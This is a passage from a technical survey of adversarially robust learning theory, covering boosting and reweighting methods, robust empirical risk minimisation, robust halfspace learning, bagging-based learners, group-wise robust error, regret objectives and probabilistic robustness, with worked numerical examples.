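Boosting is an older family of methods that retrain on reweighted data and combine the resulting classifiers in a vote. In 2020, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro used it for robust learning under the assumption that OPT is zero. Unlike the game-based algorithm, which needs an exact ERM oracle, their method needs only a learner that does reasonably well on data that a classifier in H can fit perfectly.

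Their procedure for the training set starts with equal weights on all copies of all examples. In each round, it draws a small sample according to the weights and runs the learner on it, repeating until the copies that the resulting classifier gets wrong carry at most a third of the total weight. It then lowers the weight of every copy that the classifier gets right. After about 112 ln N rounds, where N is the number of copies, at least five ninths of the classifiers are right for each copy. The majority vote therefore has zero robust error on the training set. For 1,000 images with 666 copies each, this takes about 1,500 rounds.

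Realisability guarantees that the requirement of at most a third can be met. If some h* in H is right on every copy, it has zero error under any weights, so a competent learner can always find a classifier that meets the requirement. If N5 and P1 share the point 0, the weights can end up with half of the total on the negative copy there and half on the positive one. Every classifier then gets exactly half of the total wrong, whichever label it gives 0, so the step that repeats until the error falls to a third never ends.

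Reweighting can create the conflict even when it is absent at the start. In the ten-example case, suppose each mistake multiplies a copy's weight by 1.5, but nothing keeps the weight of each example at 1. In round 1, the threshold above 0 misclassifies a weight of 4 and the one below 0 misclassifies a weight of 5, so ERM returns the one above 0. In round 2, these weights are 6 and 5, so ERM returns the one below 0. That threshold misclassifies all five copies of N5, so their weights rise. In round 3, the weights are 6 and 7.5, and ERM returns the threshold above 0 again.

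The two thresholds alternate forever. After any odd number of rounds, the threshold above 0 has one more vote, and the majority's robust error is 40%, the same as plain ERM's. A growing share of the total weight accumulates at 0, and in round 14 every threshold misclassifies more than a third of the total weight, so the boosting procedure would be stuck.

The two algorithms differ in what the adversary controls. With one distribution over all copies, the adversary can shift weight from one example to another, and N5's weight grows each time the learner misclassifies it. The learner then tries to get every copy right in most rounds, which is the correct aim only if it is possible. With a separate distribution for each example, the adversary can move weight only among that example's own copies, so the learner can give up on N5 and its loss from doing so stays fixed at one error.

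Montasser and colleagues add a second layer of boosting to keep the number of training examples independent of k. This layer draws a few copies, replaces each with its original example, and runs the first procedure on those examples alone. Each resulting classifier depends on only a few original examples, and the final vote needs only a small random selection of these classifiers. A small part of the training data therefore determines the final predictor completely, which leaves it little room to overfit the rest. The number of calls to the learner grows with the square of log m + log k.

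For methods that treat the learner as a black box, the number of calls to it must grow with k. Montasser and colleagues construct perturbation sets of size k for which any such method needs at least log k / log(2/ε) calls, unless the training set is enormous. For about a million perturbations and ε = 0.1, the bound is five calls, far below the thousands that the algorithms use.

They also considered two ways to extend their method to OPT above zero. One takes time exponential in the VC dimension of the learner's output. The other, a form of boosting for noisy data, requires the learner to reach an accuracy that depends on k², so the sample size also depends on k.

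### When the adversary must choose in advance

An adversary who applies the same transformation to every input needs only a single distribution over the list 𝒯 of transformations. Montasser, Shao and Abbe give an algorithm for this case. In each round, it repeatedly draws a transformation according to the current weights and a training example uniformly at random, then runs ERM on the transformed examples. It then multiplies each transformation's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the new classifier's error under that transformation. For 1,000 images and ten transformations, it keeps ten weights, whereas the algorithm of Feige and colleagues would keep 10,000.

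In the previous section, ERM chose classifier F, which has 50% error under one transformation and none under the other nine, over G, which has 6% error under each. The new algorithm corrects this choice by giving the damaging transformation more weight. If the factor is e^(0.1 × error), that transformation's weight rises by about 5% per round relative to the others. After five rounds it exceeds 12% of the total, so F's weighted error exceeds 6% and ERM returns G. Since G's error is the same under every transformation, the relative weights then stop changing and ERM continues to return G.

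After R = 8 ln|𝒯|/ε² rounds, a classifier drawn at random from the list has an error at most ε above the lowest achievable worst-case error, under every transformation. For ten transformations and ε = 0.1, this takes about 1,840 rounds. In the example, five of those rounds use F, which raises the expected error under the damaging transformation from 6% to 6.12%.

This guarantee has no factor of 2 because it applies to a classifier drawn at random. It also needs less data than the guarantee for the majority vote, with a sample size proportional to 1/ε² rather than 1/ε⁴. If training error is reliable for every classifier in H under every transformation, it is also reliable for an average over classifiers. A learner who needs a single fixed classifier can still take a majority vote, but this doubles the bound, as before, because the vote is wrong only when at least half the classifiers are wrong.

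### Robust error that falls on one group

A classifier can have a low robust error overall but a high one on part of the data. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system has a robust error of 1% over the frames of a video. Isolated errors may do little harm, but the same number on neighbouring frames could leave the car blind for a stretch of road. They also mention an adversary who targets a particular demographic group.

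Suppose 100 images fall into ten groups of ten. Classifier A fails on eight images in one group and on no others, while classifier B fails on one image in every group. A has the lower robust error, 8% against 10%, so even an exact RERM procedure selects A over B. ERM on the augmented dataset does the same if every failed image has the same number of misclassified copies. But A's robust error in its worst group is 80%, compared with 10% for B.

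The remedy is to add a second layer of weights, on groups. Each group starts with the same weight, which its examples share equally. The algorithm of Feige and colleagues runs with these example weights and returns a majority vote. The outer layer then multiplies each group's weight by 1 − β(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the group's robust error and β is a small positive number, so that the weight falls most for groups where the vote did well. Finally, it rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

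In the example, suppose the inner algorithm returns whichever of A and B has the lower weighted robust error, and set β = 1/2. In the first round it returns A, which again has the lower error, 8% against B's 10%. A's bad group then keeps nine tenths of its weight and the other groups keep half, so after rescaling the bad group has a sixth of the total weight. This raises A's weighted error to 13.3% while B's stays at 10%, and the algorithm returns B from then on.

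The benchmark for this method is OPT_max, the lowest worst-group robust error of any single classifier in H. Ahmadi and colleagues state that a majority vote over the outer rounds has a robust error of at most 2(OPT_max + ε) in every group of the training set. Their proof wrongly assumes that the robust error of each inner vote is no higher than the average robust error of its members. The three classifiers in the earlier example each have a robust error of 20%, but their vote has 30%. Correcting the proof raises the factor in the bound from 2 to 4, because each of the two layers of voting contributes a factor of 2.

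A small change recovers the factor of 2. The outer layer should update the group weights using the inner classifiers' average error on each example's worst copy, instead of the error of their vote. At the end, the learner should take one vote over all the classifiers from all rounds. It then goes from an average to a majority only once, so it loses only one factor of 2.

Either version takes a lot of computation. The analysis uses 9 ln g/ε² outer rounds for g groups, and each outer round contains 36 ln k/ε² inner rounds for k perturbations. With ten groups, 100 perturbations and ε = 0.1, that comes to about 34 million ERM calls.

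Small groups also need far more data. For new inputs, the bound on a group's robust error contains a term equal to ε divided by the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 1% of the inputs, ε must be 0.001 to reduce this term to 10%. The sample size required for the vote grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the sample size by about a trillion.

OPT_max is a weak benchmark when the groups differ in difficulty. If no classifier can get below 30% error in one group, OPT_max is at least 30%, and the guarantee permits errors of 60% in all the others, even if each of them has a classifier with 1% error. Rothblum and Yona proved in 2021 that, for ordinary error, a learner can do nearly as well in each group as the best classifier for that group alone. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for robust error under their conditions.

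One of those conditions is that the final classifier is not given the group an input belongs to. Earlier methods could handle robust error in groups, but they used group membership when making predictions. This may be undesirable when the groups are demographic. When the groups are the objects to recognise, such as stop signs, group membership is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

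## Minimising worst-case training error directly

RERM counts each failed example once, however many of its copies are wrong. In the ten-example case, a threshold above 0 fails on four examples and a threshold below 0 fails on only one, so RERM returns a threshold below 0. For X, Y and the ten deserving employees, it returns a classifier with two failures, where ERM's had ten. It also gives the right answer for both groupings of the 50 copies, because it takes into account which copies come from the same example.

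RERM attains OPT on the training set by definition. Repeated reweighting approximates RERM with ERM calls, but it guarantees only 2 OPT + ε for a majority vote. However, RERM can be very hard to compute, and its low training error may not carry over to new inputs.

### Deciding which examples to give up

For thresholds, RERM is no harder than ERM. A threshold fails on a positive example if it lies above the example's lowest copy, and on a negative example if it lies at or below the highest copy. The learner can therefore replace each positive example with its lowest copy and each negative example with its highest, then run ERM. In the ten-example case, this puts P1 to P4 and N5 at 0, P5 at 0.75 and N1 to N4 at −0.75. A threshold just below 0 makes one error on these ten points and a threshold just above 0 makes four, so ERM now chooses correctly.

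The shortcut works because the most dangerous copy is the same for every threshold. In richer classes it depends on the classifier, and the learner has to find which examples to give up so that it can classify every copy of the others correctly. It can test any one choice with an exact ERM oracle by removing those examples, running ERM on all copies of the rest and checking for errors. But with 1,000 examples and an OPT of 1%, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten examples to give up, which is too many to test.

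ERM and RERM differ most clearly in difficulty when H is unrestricted and there are three or more labels. ERM then only requires giving each point its most common label, while Dai and colleagues point out that RERM is NP-hard.

### Halfspaces

A halfspace, or linear classifier, computes a weighted sum w·x of the input's coordinates and answers +1 if the sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Suppose the adversary can change every coordinate by up to γ. Its best attack moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which shifts the sum by γ times the total size of the weights. The halfspace therefore withstands every perturbation of (x, y) if, apart from ties at the boundary,

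$$y\,(w\cdot x)\ \ge\ \gamma\sum_j |w_j|.$$

So although U(x) is infinite, checking an example takes one line of arithmetic. If OPT is zero, polynomial-time algorithms can also find a suitable w, for this and many other kinds of perturbation. When every w must fail on some examples, the problem is harder. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, note that earlier hardness results show that it is intractable to find a halfspace with robust error at most OPT + ε.

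Finding the halfspace with the fewest ordinary errors is already NP-hard, so the adversary is not the only cause of the difficulty. But requiring robustness can make an easy problem hard. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite artificial tasks that are easy to learn without an adversary and, under cryptographic assumptions, hard to learn robustly. They also cite a hardness result for classifiers that threshold a quadratic polynomial, which holds even when OPT is zero.

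Their own algorithm for halfspaces relaxes the goal in two ways. The learner's halfspace has to withstand only perturbations of size (1 − ν)γ, while OPT still refers to size γ. Its robust error may also be up to (1 + δ) OPT + ε. The algorithm relies on an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and, if some halfspace withstands all perturbations of size γ on them, makes at most M mistakes. It builds up a list of examples as follows:

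1. Run the online learner on the list to get a halfspace.
2. Find the training examples on which this halfspace fails. If there are none, stop and return it.
3. Otherwise, toss a coin and either return the halfspace or add one of the failed examples, chosen at random, to the list.

The added example may mislead the online learner if the best halfspace also gets it wrong. Suppose the best halfspace fails on ten examples and the current one fails on 20. The best halfspace gets at least ten of those 20 right, so a random draw picks one of them at least half the time. After about M such draws in a row, the online learner has reached its limit on mistakes, so its halfspace must be good. A single run rarely produces that many in a row, so the algorithm repeats the procedure a number of times exponential in M and keeps the best result.

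For L2 perturbations, M is of order 1/γ² when ν is fixed, and the running time is 2 to a power of order 1/γ², times a polynomial in the dimension d and 1/ε. Halving γ raises the exponential part to the fourth power. For L∞ perturbations, M has an extra factor of log d, so the exponential part becomes d to a power of order 1/γ².

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no learner restricted to halfspaces could do substantially better for L∞, at least when ν is small. Their proof assumed the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that no subexponential algorithm can tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. This hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a subexponential algorithm that decides satisfiability exactly, so it can also tell these two kinds of formula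 apart. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler, later refutation. The halfspace proof therefore no longer gives a reason to think a much faster algorithm is impossible, but this doesn't provide such an algorithm.

### Retraining only on the current worst perturbations

Alternating between attack and training imitates RERM with less computation. For each example, the attack returns a copy that the current classifier gets wrong, or any copy if the classifier gets them all right. ERM then trains on the returned copies, and the process repeats. Each example contributes one copy per round, so N5 can no longer count five times.

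In the ten-example case, this procedure may never settle. All of N5's copies are at 0, so the attack always returns 0 for N5. What it returns for P1 to P4 depends on the current threshold:

| Current threshold | Robust error | Copy returned for each of P1 to P4 | ERM then returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 40% | 0, the only wrong copy | a threshold below 0 |
| below 0 | 10% | any, since all are right; suppose 0.75 | a threshold above 0 |

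With the threshold above 0, the attack returns four positive copies and one negative copy at 0, and ERM moves the threshold below 0. The new threshold classifies every copy of P1 to P4 correctly. If the attack now returns their copies at 0.75, only N5's copy is at 0, and a threshold above 0 makes no errors on the new data. The procedure then alternates between the good and the bad threshold forever.

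The outcome depends on which harmless copies the attack returns. If it always returned the copies at 0, ERM would keep the good threshold. If it picks a copy at random, there is a 41% chance that none of the four is at 0 and a 41% chance that exactly one is. In the second case, ERM faces a tie. If it breaks ties by a coin toss, it abandons the good threshold about 61% of the time and returns the bad one in about 38% of all rounds.

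The procedure discards the copies that ruled out the bad threshold as soon as ERM has moved away from it. One remedy is to keep the copies from all rounds, including repeats, and train on the whole collection. N5 then adds a negative copy at 0 in every round, while P1 to P4 add four positive copies there only after a round with the bad threshold. The two sides balance when the bad threshold appears in a quarter of the rounds, so a majority vote over a long run is correct. Each of P1 to P4 therefore appears at 0 a quarter of the time, the same probability as in the adversary's best strategy in the previous section.

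Keeping each copy only once can be worse than forgetting copies. If the attack returns a different copy of N5 each time, all five eventually enter the collection, along with only one copy at 0 from each of P1 to P4. This recreates the augmented dataset, so ERM returns the same bad threshold. Every copy that this threshold misclassifies is already in the collection, so later rounds change nothing.

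The learner can avoid this by recording which example each copy came from and running RERM on the collected copies. Robust error on the collected copies can't exceed robust error on all copies, so the minimum on the collection is at most OPT. If the attack finds no additional failed example, the classifier's true robust error on the training set equals this minimum, and the classifier is optimal. Otherwise, the collection gains a new copy, which can happen at most mk times for m examples with k copies each. The learner doesn't have to list every copy in advance, but it still has to solve RERM on the smaller collection.

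The alternation does not show that neural networks behave this way. Gradient training changes the parameters a little at a time, so the network retains some effect of earlier attacks. The attacks also usually select the copy with the highest smooth loss, which differs even between copies that are all classified correctly. With the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y(z − t))) for a copy at z, a threshold t and a label y = ±1, the lowest copy of a positive example always has the highest loss, so the attack returns 0 for P1 to P4 wherever the threshold is. Gradient descent on t then settles at about −0.23, which fails only on N5. A smooth loss does not guarantee so few failures in general, because one example far on the wrong side can outweigh several that are only just wrong.

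### New inputs when each has at most k perturbations

When each input has at most k possible perturbations, RERM's training error is a reliable guide to its robust error on new inputs. How reliable it is depends on the VC dimension of the robust loss, which is the largest number of examples on which classifiers in H can produce every pattern of robust failures and successes. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) show in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* that this dimension is at most of order VC(H) log k.

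*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) has a short proof of a slightly weaker bound. Suppose H can produce all 2^m patterns on m examples. These examples have at most km perturbed versions between them, and the labels of the versions determine the pattern of failures. A class of VC dimension d can label km points in at most about (km)^d ways, so

$$2^m\le O\big((km)^d\big)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\le O(d\log(dk)).$$

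A class of VC dimension 1 can label N points in at most N + 1 ways. With PatchCleanser's 666 masked copies per example, 2^m can be at most 666m + 1, so m is at most 13. With a million copies per example, m is at most 24.

The usual theory for ordinary error then applies, and a sample of order (VC(H) log k + log(1/δ))/ε² brings RERM within ε of OPT on new inputs. An earlier bound by the same three researchers grew like k log k. For 666 copies, k log k is about 4,300, while log k is about 6.5. In 2019 it was still unknown whether a logarithmic dependence on k was enough for RERM.

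### When perturbation sets have no size limit

The bound becomes useless as k grows without limit, and RERM itself can then fail. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even though OPT is zero.

An example of their construction uses 300 inputs, all labelled positive, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of 100 inputs, H contains one classifier that fails on exactly those. It labels a single version of each of the 100 inputs negative and every other point positive, and no two classifiers share a negative point. The VC dimension is 1 because any two points are either negative under the same classifier, and so always have equal labels, or are never both negative.

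Now suppose only 200 of the inputs ever occur, all equally often, and the learner does not know which. The classifier that fails on the other 100 has zero robust error. The learner sees 100 examples and can reject every classifier that fails on one of them. Each remaining classifier fails on 100 unseen inputs. At least half of the unseen inputs do occur, but the learner cannot tell from the data which ones. On average, at least 50 of the 100 failures therefore fall on inputs that occur, which gives a robust error of at least 25%, even though RERM's robust error on the training set is zero.

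Montasser and colleagues prove that any proper learner has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. To make this hold for every sample size, they combine constructions of every size into one class and make the classifiers from each construction fail on all the others.

The perturbation sets have to be enormous. There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose 100 inputs out of 300, and each input appears in a third of them, so each input must have more than 10⁸¹ versions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 187, roughly the scale of the sample that the learner would need. This fits a lower bound that Montasser and colleagues derive from their construction. They show that proper learners sometimes need a number of examples that grows with log k, where k is the number of versions of each input.

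A learner that is allowed to output a classifier outside H can easily avoid this failure in the example. At most one classifier in H labels any given version negative, so a majority vote of any three different classifiers in H is correct on every version of every input.

Montasser and colleagues show that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. Their method runs RERM on small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting. But the sample size in their guarantee can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and the method needs on the order of n^d RERM calls for n examples and VC dimension d. With 1,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10, that is about 10³⁰ calls.

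### Unrealisable data: remove the failures, then boost

That boosting method requires OPT to be zero, but one extra RERM call extends it to data where OPT is positive. The call returns a classifier in H that fails on as few training examples as possible. The learner removes those examples and runs boosting on the rest, which the returned classifier labels correctly under every perturbation. No classifier in H can do this for a larger subset, because it would then fail on fewer examples than the minimum.

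In the ten-example case, RERM's threshold fails only on N5, so boosting runs on the other nine examples. Removing N5 removes the conflict at 0 that would stall boosting, and a good classifier then exists for any weights. Yang and colleagues' method does the same for an unrestricted class of classifiers, deleting as few examples as possible to leave the labels far enough apart.

The boosted vote fails on no more training examples than RERM's own classifier. Boosting continues after the first call because that classifier's training error may be a poor guide to its error on new inputs, for the reason the 300 inputs show. The vote, however, is completely determined by a small part of the data. Boosting takes a number of rounds logarithmic in the sample size, and each round needs only enough examples for a weak learner, one that brings robust error down to a third when OPT is zero. Montasser and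 colleagues prove that if M examples suffice for that, a sample of order M/ε², up to logarithmic factors, brings the vote's robust error within ε of OPT.

Only the first RERM call involves unrealisable data. For halfspaces, that call is intractable, while polynomial-time algorithms can solve the later ones.

### Bagging

Two papers in 2026 replaced the complicated 2019 learner with bagging, an old technique that trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, covers the case where OPT is zero. For each resample, the method picks a number t between a quarter of n and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the majority vote has a robust error of order

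$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

whatever the perturbation sets are. The required sample size is therefore linear in the VC dimension d.

The proof depends on when the adversary chooses. If a rule assigns one version to each input before training, robust learning against that rule is ordinary learning on altered inputs, and a classifier that fits n examples perfectly has an error of roughly d/n on new ones. One such rule picks, for each input, the version that the largest share of possible RERM classifiers get wrong. This choice depends on the distribution of training sets but not on any particular one, so the same bound applies. For most inputs, only a small share of the classifiers get even the worst version wrong, so a vote among them gets it right. A single RERM classifier lacks this protection because the adversary can choose a version after seeing it.

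The learner has only one training set, so it resamples that set instead of drawing new ones. When t is large, a resample of t examples drawn with replacement from the t training examples omits any given example about 37% of the time. The omitted example then serves as a test input.

The number of RERM calls is of order d* + log(1/δ), where d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in H for which every possible combination of answers occurs on some input. For thresholds it is 1, because no input is negative under a lower threshold and positive under a higher one. For many natural classes d* is close to d, but it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1.

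Montasser also proves that this dependence on d* is unavoidable for a learner that can access H only through a RERM oracle. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with the largest possible d* on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3. When d is 10, 2,046 calls are too few, whereas three ERM calls and a vote are enough in ordinary learning.

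If there are fewer than d* returned classifiers, the proof finds two points with opposite correct labels to which each classifier gives the same label. One point is a possible perturbation of a positive test example and the other of a negative one, but the learner has almost no information about which is which, so it is wrong about half the time however it labels them. Extra training examples do not help, because the test example almost always comes from a part of the input space that the training sample missed.

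For unrealisable data, Montasser uses bagging as the weak learner in the subset reduction. This takes on the order of d* log n calls when δ is fixed, and the robust error exceeds OPT by at most the order of √(d/n) · log n.

### Binomial bagging and a learned cutoff

Hanneke and Shaeiri, working independently, remove the logarithm. Their paper, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, introduces binomial bagging, which keeps each training example with probability 1/2 and runs RERM on those it keeps. The exact version runs RERM on every subset of the data and scores each point by the share of the resulting classifiers that label it positive.

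When OPT is zero, a cutoff of 1/2 is enough, and a counting argument explains why. Remove one example at a time, build the vote from the others and test it on the removed example. Suppose the vote fails in q of these tests, and fix the version it gets wrong in each. Three facts then limit q:

- For each of the q examples, at least half of the classifiers trained without it are wrong on its version. Averaging over all subsets, a classifier is wrong on at least a quarter of the q versions.
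- A classifier trained on an example is right on all its versions. If a classifier is wrong on r of the q versions, its subset must omit all r of those examples, and only a fraction 2^(−r) of subsets do.
- A class of VC dimension d can produce only about (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q points.

Many subsets must therefore produce patterns with many errors, but each such pattern is extremely rare, and there are too few patterns to account for that many subsets. The paper concludes that q is at most 60d. For a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 examples, at most 600 tests (0.6%) can fail.

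When OPT is above zero, a fixed cutoff of 1/2 can misclassify examples that another cutoff would get right. In the previous section, three classifiers each failed on two of the same three examples, so their vote failed on all three. Suppose those examples are positive and the classifiers make no mistakes on negative ones. The worst versions of the three examples then score 1/3, while negative examples score 0, so a cutoff of 1/4 would classify them all correctly. The learner therefore holds back a third of the data and chooses the cutoff with the lowest robust error on it. It averages the scores over many initial segments of the remaining data.

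With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is then at most

$$\mathrm{OPT}+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{OPT}\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for some constant C. The excess over OPT is at worst of order √(d/n), and it is smaller when OPT is small. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1%. If OPT is 1%, the two terms in the bracket add up to only about 0.11%, ignoring δ.

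The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ.

| Method | Conditions | Robust error above OPT | RERM calls | Calls on unrealisable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single RERM call | at most k perturbations per input | √(d log k / n) | 1 | 1 |
| Bagging | OPT is zero | d/n | d* | none |
| Subset reduction, then boosting with bagging | none | √(d/n) · log n | d* log n | 1 |
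| Exact binomial bagging with a learned cutoff | none | √(OPT · d/n) + d/n | 2^(2n/3) | nearly all |

Both bagging papers assume an exact RERM oracle that always returns the same output for the same data. Adversarial training of a neural network is not exact and generally not repeatable, so the guarantees do not cover a vote over adversarially trained networks. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* leaves open whether such a vote would improve robustness on new inputs.

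Binomial bagging in its exact form also needs far too many calls to RERM. With 300 training examples, the version for unrealisable data would run RERM on about 8 × 10⁵⁹ subsets. When OPT is zero, the algorithm can use random subsets instead of the full list, which takes on the order of d* + log(n/δ) calls for each initial segment of the data. The paper does not prove a similar reduction for the unrealisable case, where almost every call would also have to solve the kind of problem that is intractable for halfspaces.

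## Aiming at something other than worst-case error

The methods of the last two sections all try to bring worst-case error down to OPT. A classifier that attains OPT makes no mistakes if OPT is zero, but it can still be needlessly bad if OPT is high, because worst-case error doesn't measure how the classifier does on perturbations other than the worst one. So when OPT is high, a method that misses it has not necessarily failed.

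Montasser, Shao and Abbe illustrate this with three classifiers and three transformations. As before, the adversary must choose one transformation for all inputs.

| Classifier | Error under T₁ | Error under T₂ | Error under T₃ | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1% | 1% | 49% | 49% | 17% |
| h₂ | 1% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 33% |
| h₃ | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

All three classifiers have the same worst-case error, so a learner that minimises worst-case error may return h₃, which is barely better than guessing. If h₃ erred on 48% of inputs under every transformation, the learner would have to return it, because its worst-case error would be the lowest. A single ERM run on all the transformed copies minimises the average error and returns h₁.

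The same thing can happen when the adversary sees each input first. Then h₁ has a robust error between 49% and 51%, and h₃ has a robust error of 49% if it errs on the same inputs every time.

### Low error on as many transformations as possible

The learner can instead give up on the transformations that no classifier handles well. It fixes an error level ε and picks the classifier whose training error is at most ε under the largest number of transformations. In the example, with ε = 3%, h₁ meets this limit under two transformations, h₂ under one and h₃ under none.

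Montasser, Shao and Abbe prove that the choice carries over to new inputs. Count the transformations under which the learner's classifier has a true error of at most 3ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, this count is no smaller than the largest number of transformations under which any single classifier in H has an error of at most ε/3. The sample size they need is of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H\circ\mathcal T)\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

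With ε = 3%, the theorem compares errors of up to 9% for the learner with errors of up to 1% for its competitors. It does not assume that any classifier does well, so it covers unrealisable data. The learner can also give some transformations more weight than others.

The method does not bound the error under the transformations it gives up, although the learner can identify them from the training data. An adversary who knows about T₃ will use it against h₁ and succeed about half the time. The method therefore suits a learner who has listed many transformations without knowing which will matter.

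### Smallest worst-case regret

Another alternative is to minimise the largest regret across transformations. A classifier's regret under a transformation T is its error under T minus OPT_T, the lowest error that any classifier in H has under T. Montasser, Shao and Abbe take this objective from work by Agarwal and Zhang on distributions with different amounts of noise.

In one example, a classifier has errors of 0, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 under four transformations, and another has an error of 1/2 under all four. Both have a worst-case error of 1/2. But the first has the lowest achievable error under every transformation, so its regret is always zero, while the second has a regret of 1/2 under the first transformation. With a sample of order (VC(H∘𝒯) + log(1/δ))/ε², the learner's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible. This result also holds for unrealisable data, and a version of the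 reweighting game achieves the goal by calling ERM repeatedly.

Minimising regret can increase the worst-case error. Suppose three classifiers have these errors under two transformations:

| Classifier | Error under T₁ | Error under T₂ | Largest error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 45% | 10% | 45% | 15% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 60% | 30% |

The learner picks B, although an adversary who chooses T₁ can then cause a 45% error rate instead of 30%. Minimizing regret makes sense if T₁ and T₂ represent two hospitals with different equipment, and neither hospital should have an error rate much higher than the best it could get. It is a less sensible goal if an attacker picks the transformation.

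A single ERM run on the transformed copies does not reliably meet either goal. ERM chooses classifier F from the earlier section, which has 50% error under one transformation and none under the other nine, over G, which has 6% error under all ten. F is the right choice if the aim is an error below 3% on as many transformations as possible, but its largest regret is 44%, compared with 6% for G. ERM would also choose a classifier with 4% error under every transformation over F, even though that classifier would not get below 3% on any of them.

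### Probabilistic robustness

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the requirement on each example instead. They fix a probability distribution over the perturbations in U(x) and a tolerance level ρ. A classifier fails on an example only if it misclassifies a random perturbation with probability greater than ρ, so the learner minimises

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\Pr_{z\sim U(x)}\big[h(z)\neq y\big]>\rho\Big].$$

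If U(x) is finite and every version has positive probability, setting ρ to zero gives back robust error.

They object to worst-case training because a few rare perturbations account for most of the accuracy it loses. They prove this for two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with L2 perturbations smaller than half the distance between the centres. For any fixed ρ above zero, the best linear classifier's failure rate exceeds the lowest possible ordinary error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d, but when ρ is zero, the gap does not shrink.

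In high dimensions, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the line between the centres. For inputs with 3,072 numbers, 99% of random perturbations of size up to ε move the input towards the boundary by less than about 4% of ε. The classifier needs very little margin to withstand them, but an attacker can move the input the full ε towards the boundary.

In the ten-example case, this change of target makes ERM's threshold better than the one just below 0. Suppose all five copies of an example are equally likely and ρ is 1/5, so one wrong copy in five is acceptable. ERM's threshold above 0 gets one copy wrong on each of P1 to P4, which is now allowed, so it fails on no examples. The threshold just below 0 gets every copy of N5 wrong, so it still fails on one example in ten. In the version with n = 100, allowing 1% of copies to be wrong reduces the failure rate of ERM's threshold from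 49.5% to zero.

ERM also has a better general guarantee here. If every example has k copies, an example that fails at level ρ has more than ρk wrong copies. By the earlier bound, the total number of copies ERM gets wrong is at most k times the number of training examples on which the most robust classifier fails. ERM's failure rate at level ρ on the training set is therefore at most OPT/ρ. With PatchCleanser's masks and ρ = 10%, the bound is 10 · OPT instead of 666 · OPT.

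This bound compares ERM with the lowest robust error, which can be much higher than the lowest failure rate at level ρ. ERM may not achieve that lower rate. Suppose one classifier misclassifies one copy of each of ten examples, and another misclassifies two copies of each of four examples. ERM picks the second because it makes eight errors instead of ten. But at ρ = 1/5, the second fails on four examples and the first fails on none.

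### Learning it with a classifier from H

Robey and colleagues construct problems in which probabilistic robustness takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while worst-case robustness takes many more, but this is not true in general. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that for every ρ below 1 there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn at level ρ. With probability at least 1/7, the learner's failure rate exceeds 1/8 even though some classifier in the class has a failure rate of zero. The perturbation sets in their proof are ordinary balls in which every point is equally likely, so the difficulty does not depend on contrived perturbations. It does require infinite perturbation sets, since a finite VC dimension is enough when the sets are finite.

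The trouble comes from the jump at ρ. A classifier that gets slightly less than a share ρ of the perturbations wrong has a loss of 0, and one that gets slightly more wrong has a loss of 1. Raman and colleagues show that a gradual loss avoids the problem. An example is

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{share of perturbations misclassified}}{\rho},\ 1\right).$$

For any class of finite VC dimension, minimising such a loss on the training set also brings it close to its minimum on new inputs. However, the gradual loss can rank classifiers differently from the loss with a jump. In the ten-example case with ρ = 1/5, each of P1 to P4 counts as a full error for the threshold above 0, so the threshold below 0 is again better, with one error against four.

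A learner can also keep the jump and accept a stricter benchmark. It minimises the training failure rate at some level ρ* below ρ, and the proof compares its failure rate at level ρ with the best possible at level ρ*. The argument places a gradual loss between the two, equal to 0 up to ρ*, rising to 1 at ρ and staying there:

1. The learner's true failure rate at level ρ is at most its true gradual loss.
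2. The true gradual loss is close to the gradual loss on the training set, because gradual losses generalise.
3. The gradual loss on the training set is at most the training failure rate at level ρ*, which the learner has minimised.

The required sample size is of order VC(H)/((ρ − ρ*)²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For ρ* = 1% and ρ = 5%, this is about 625 times the usual sample size.

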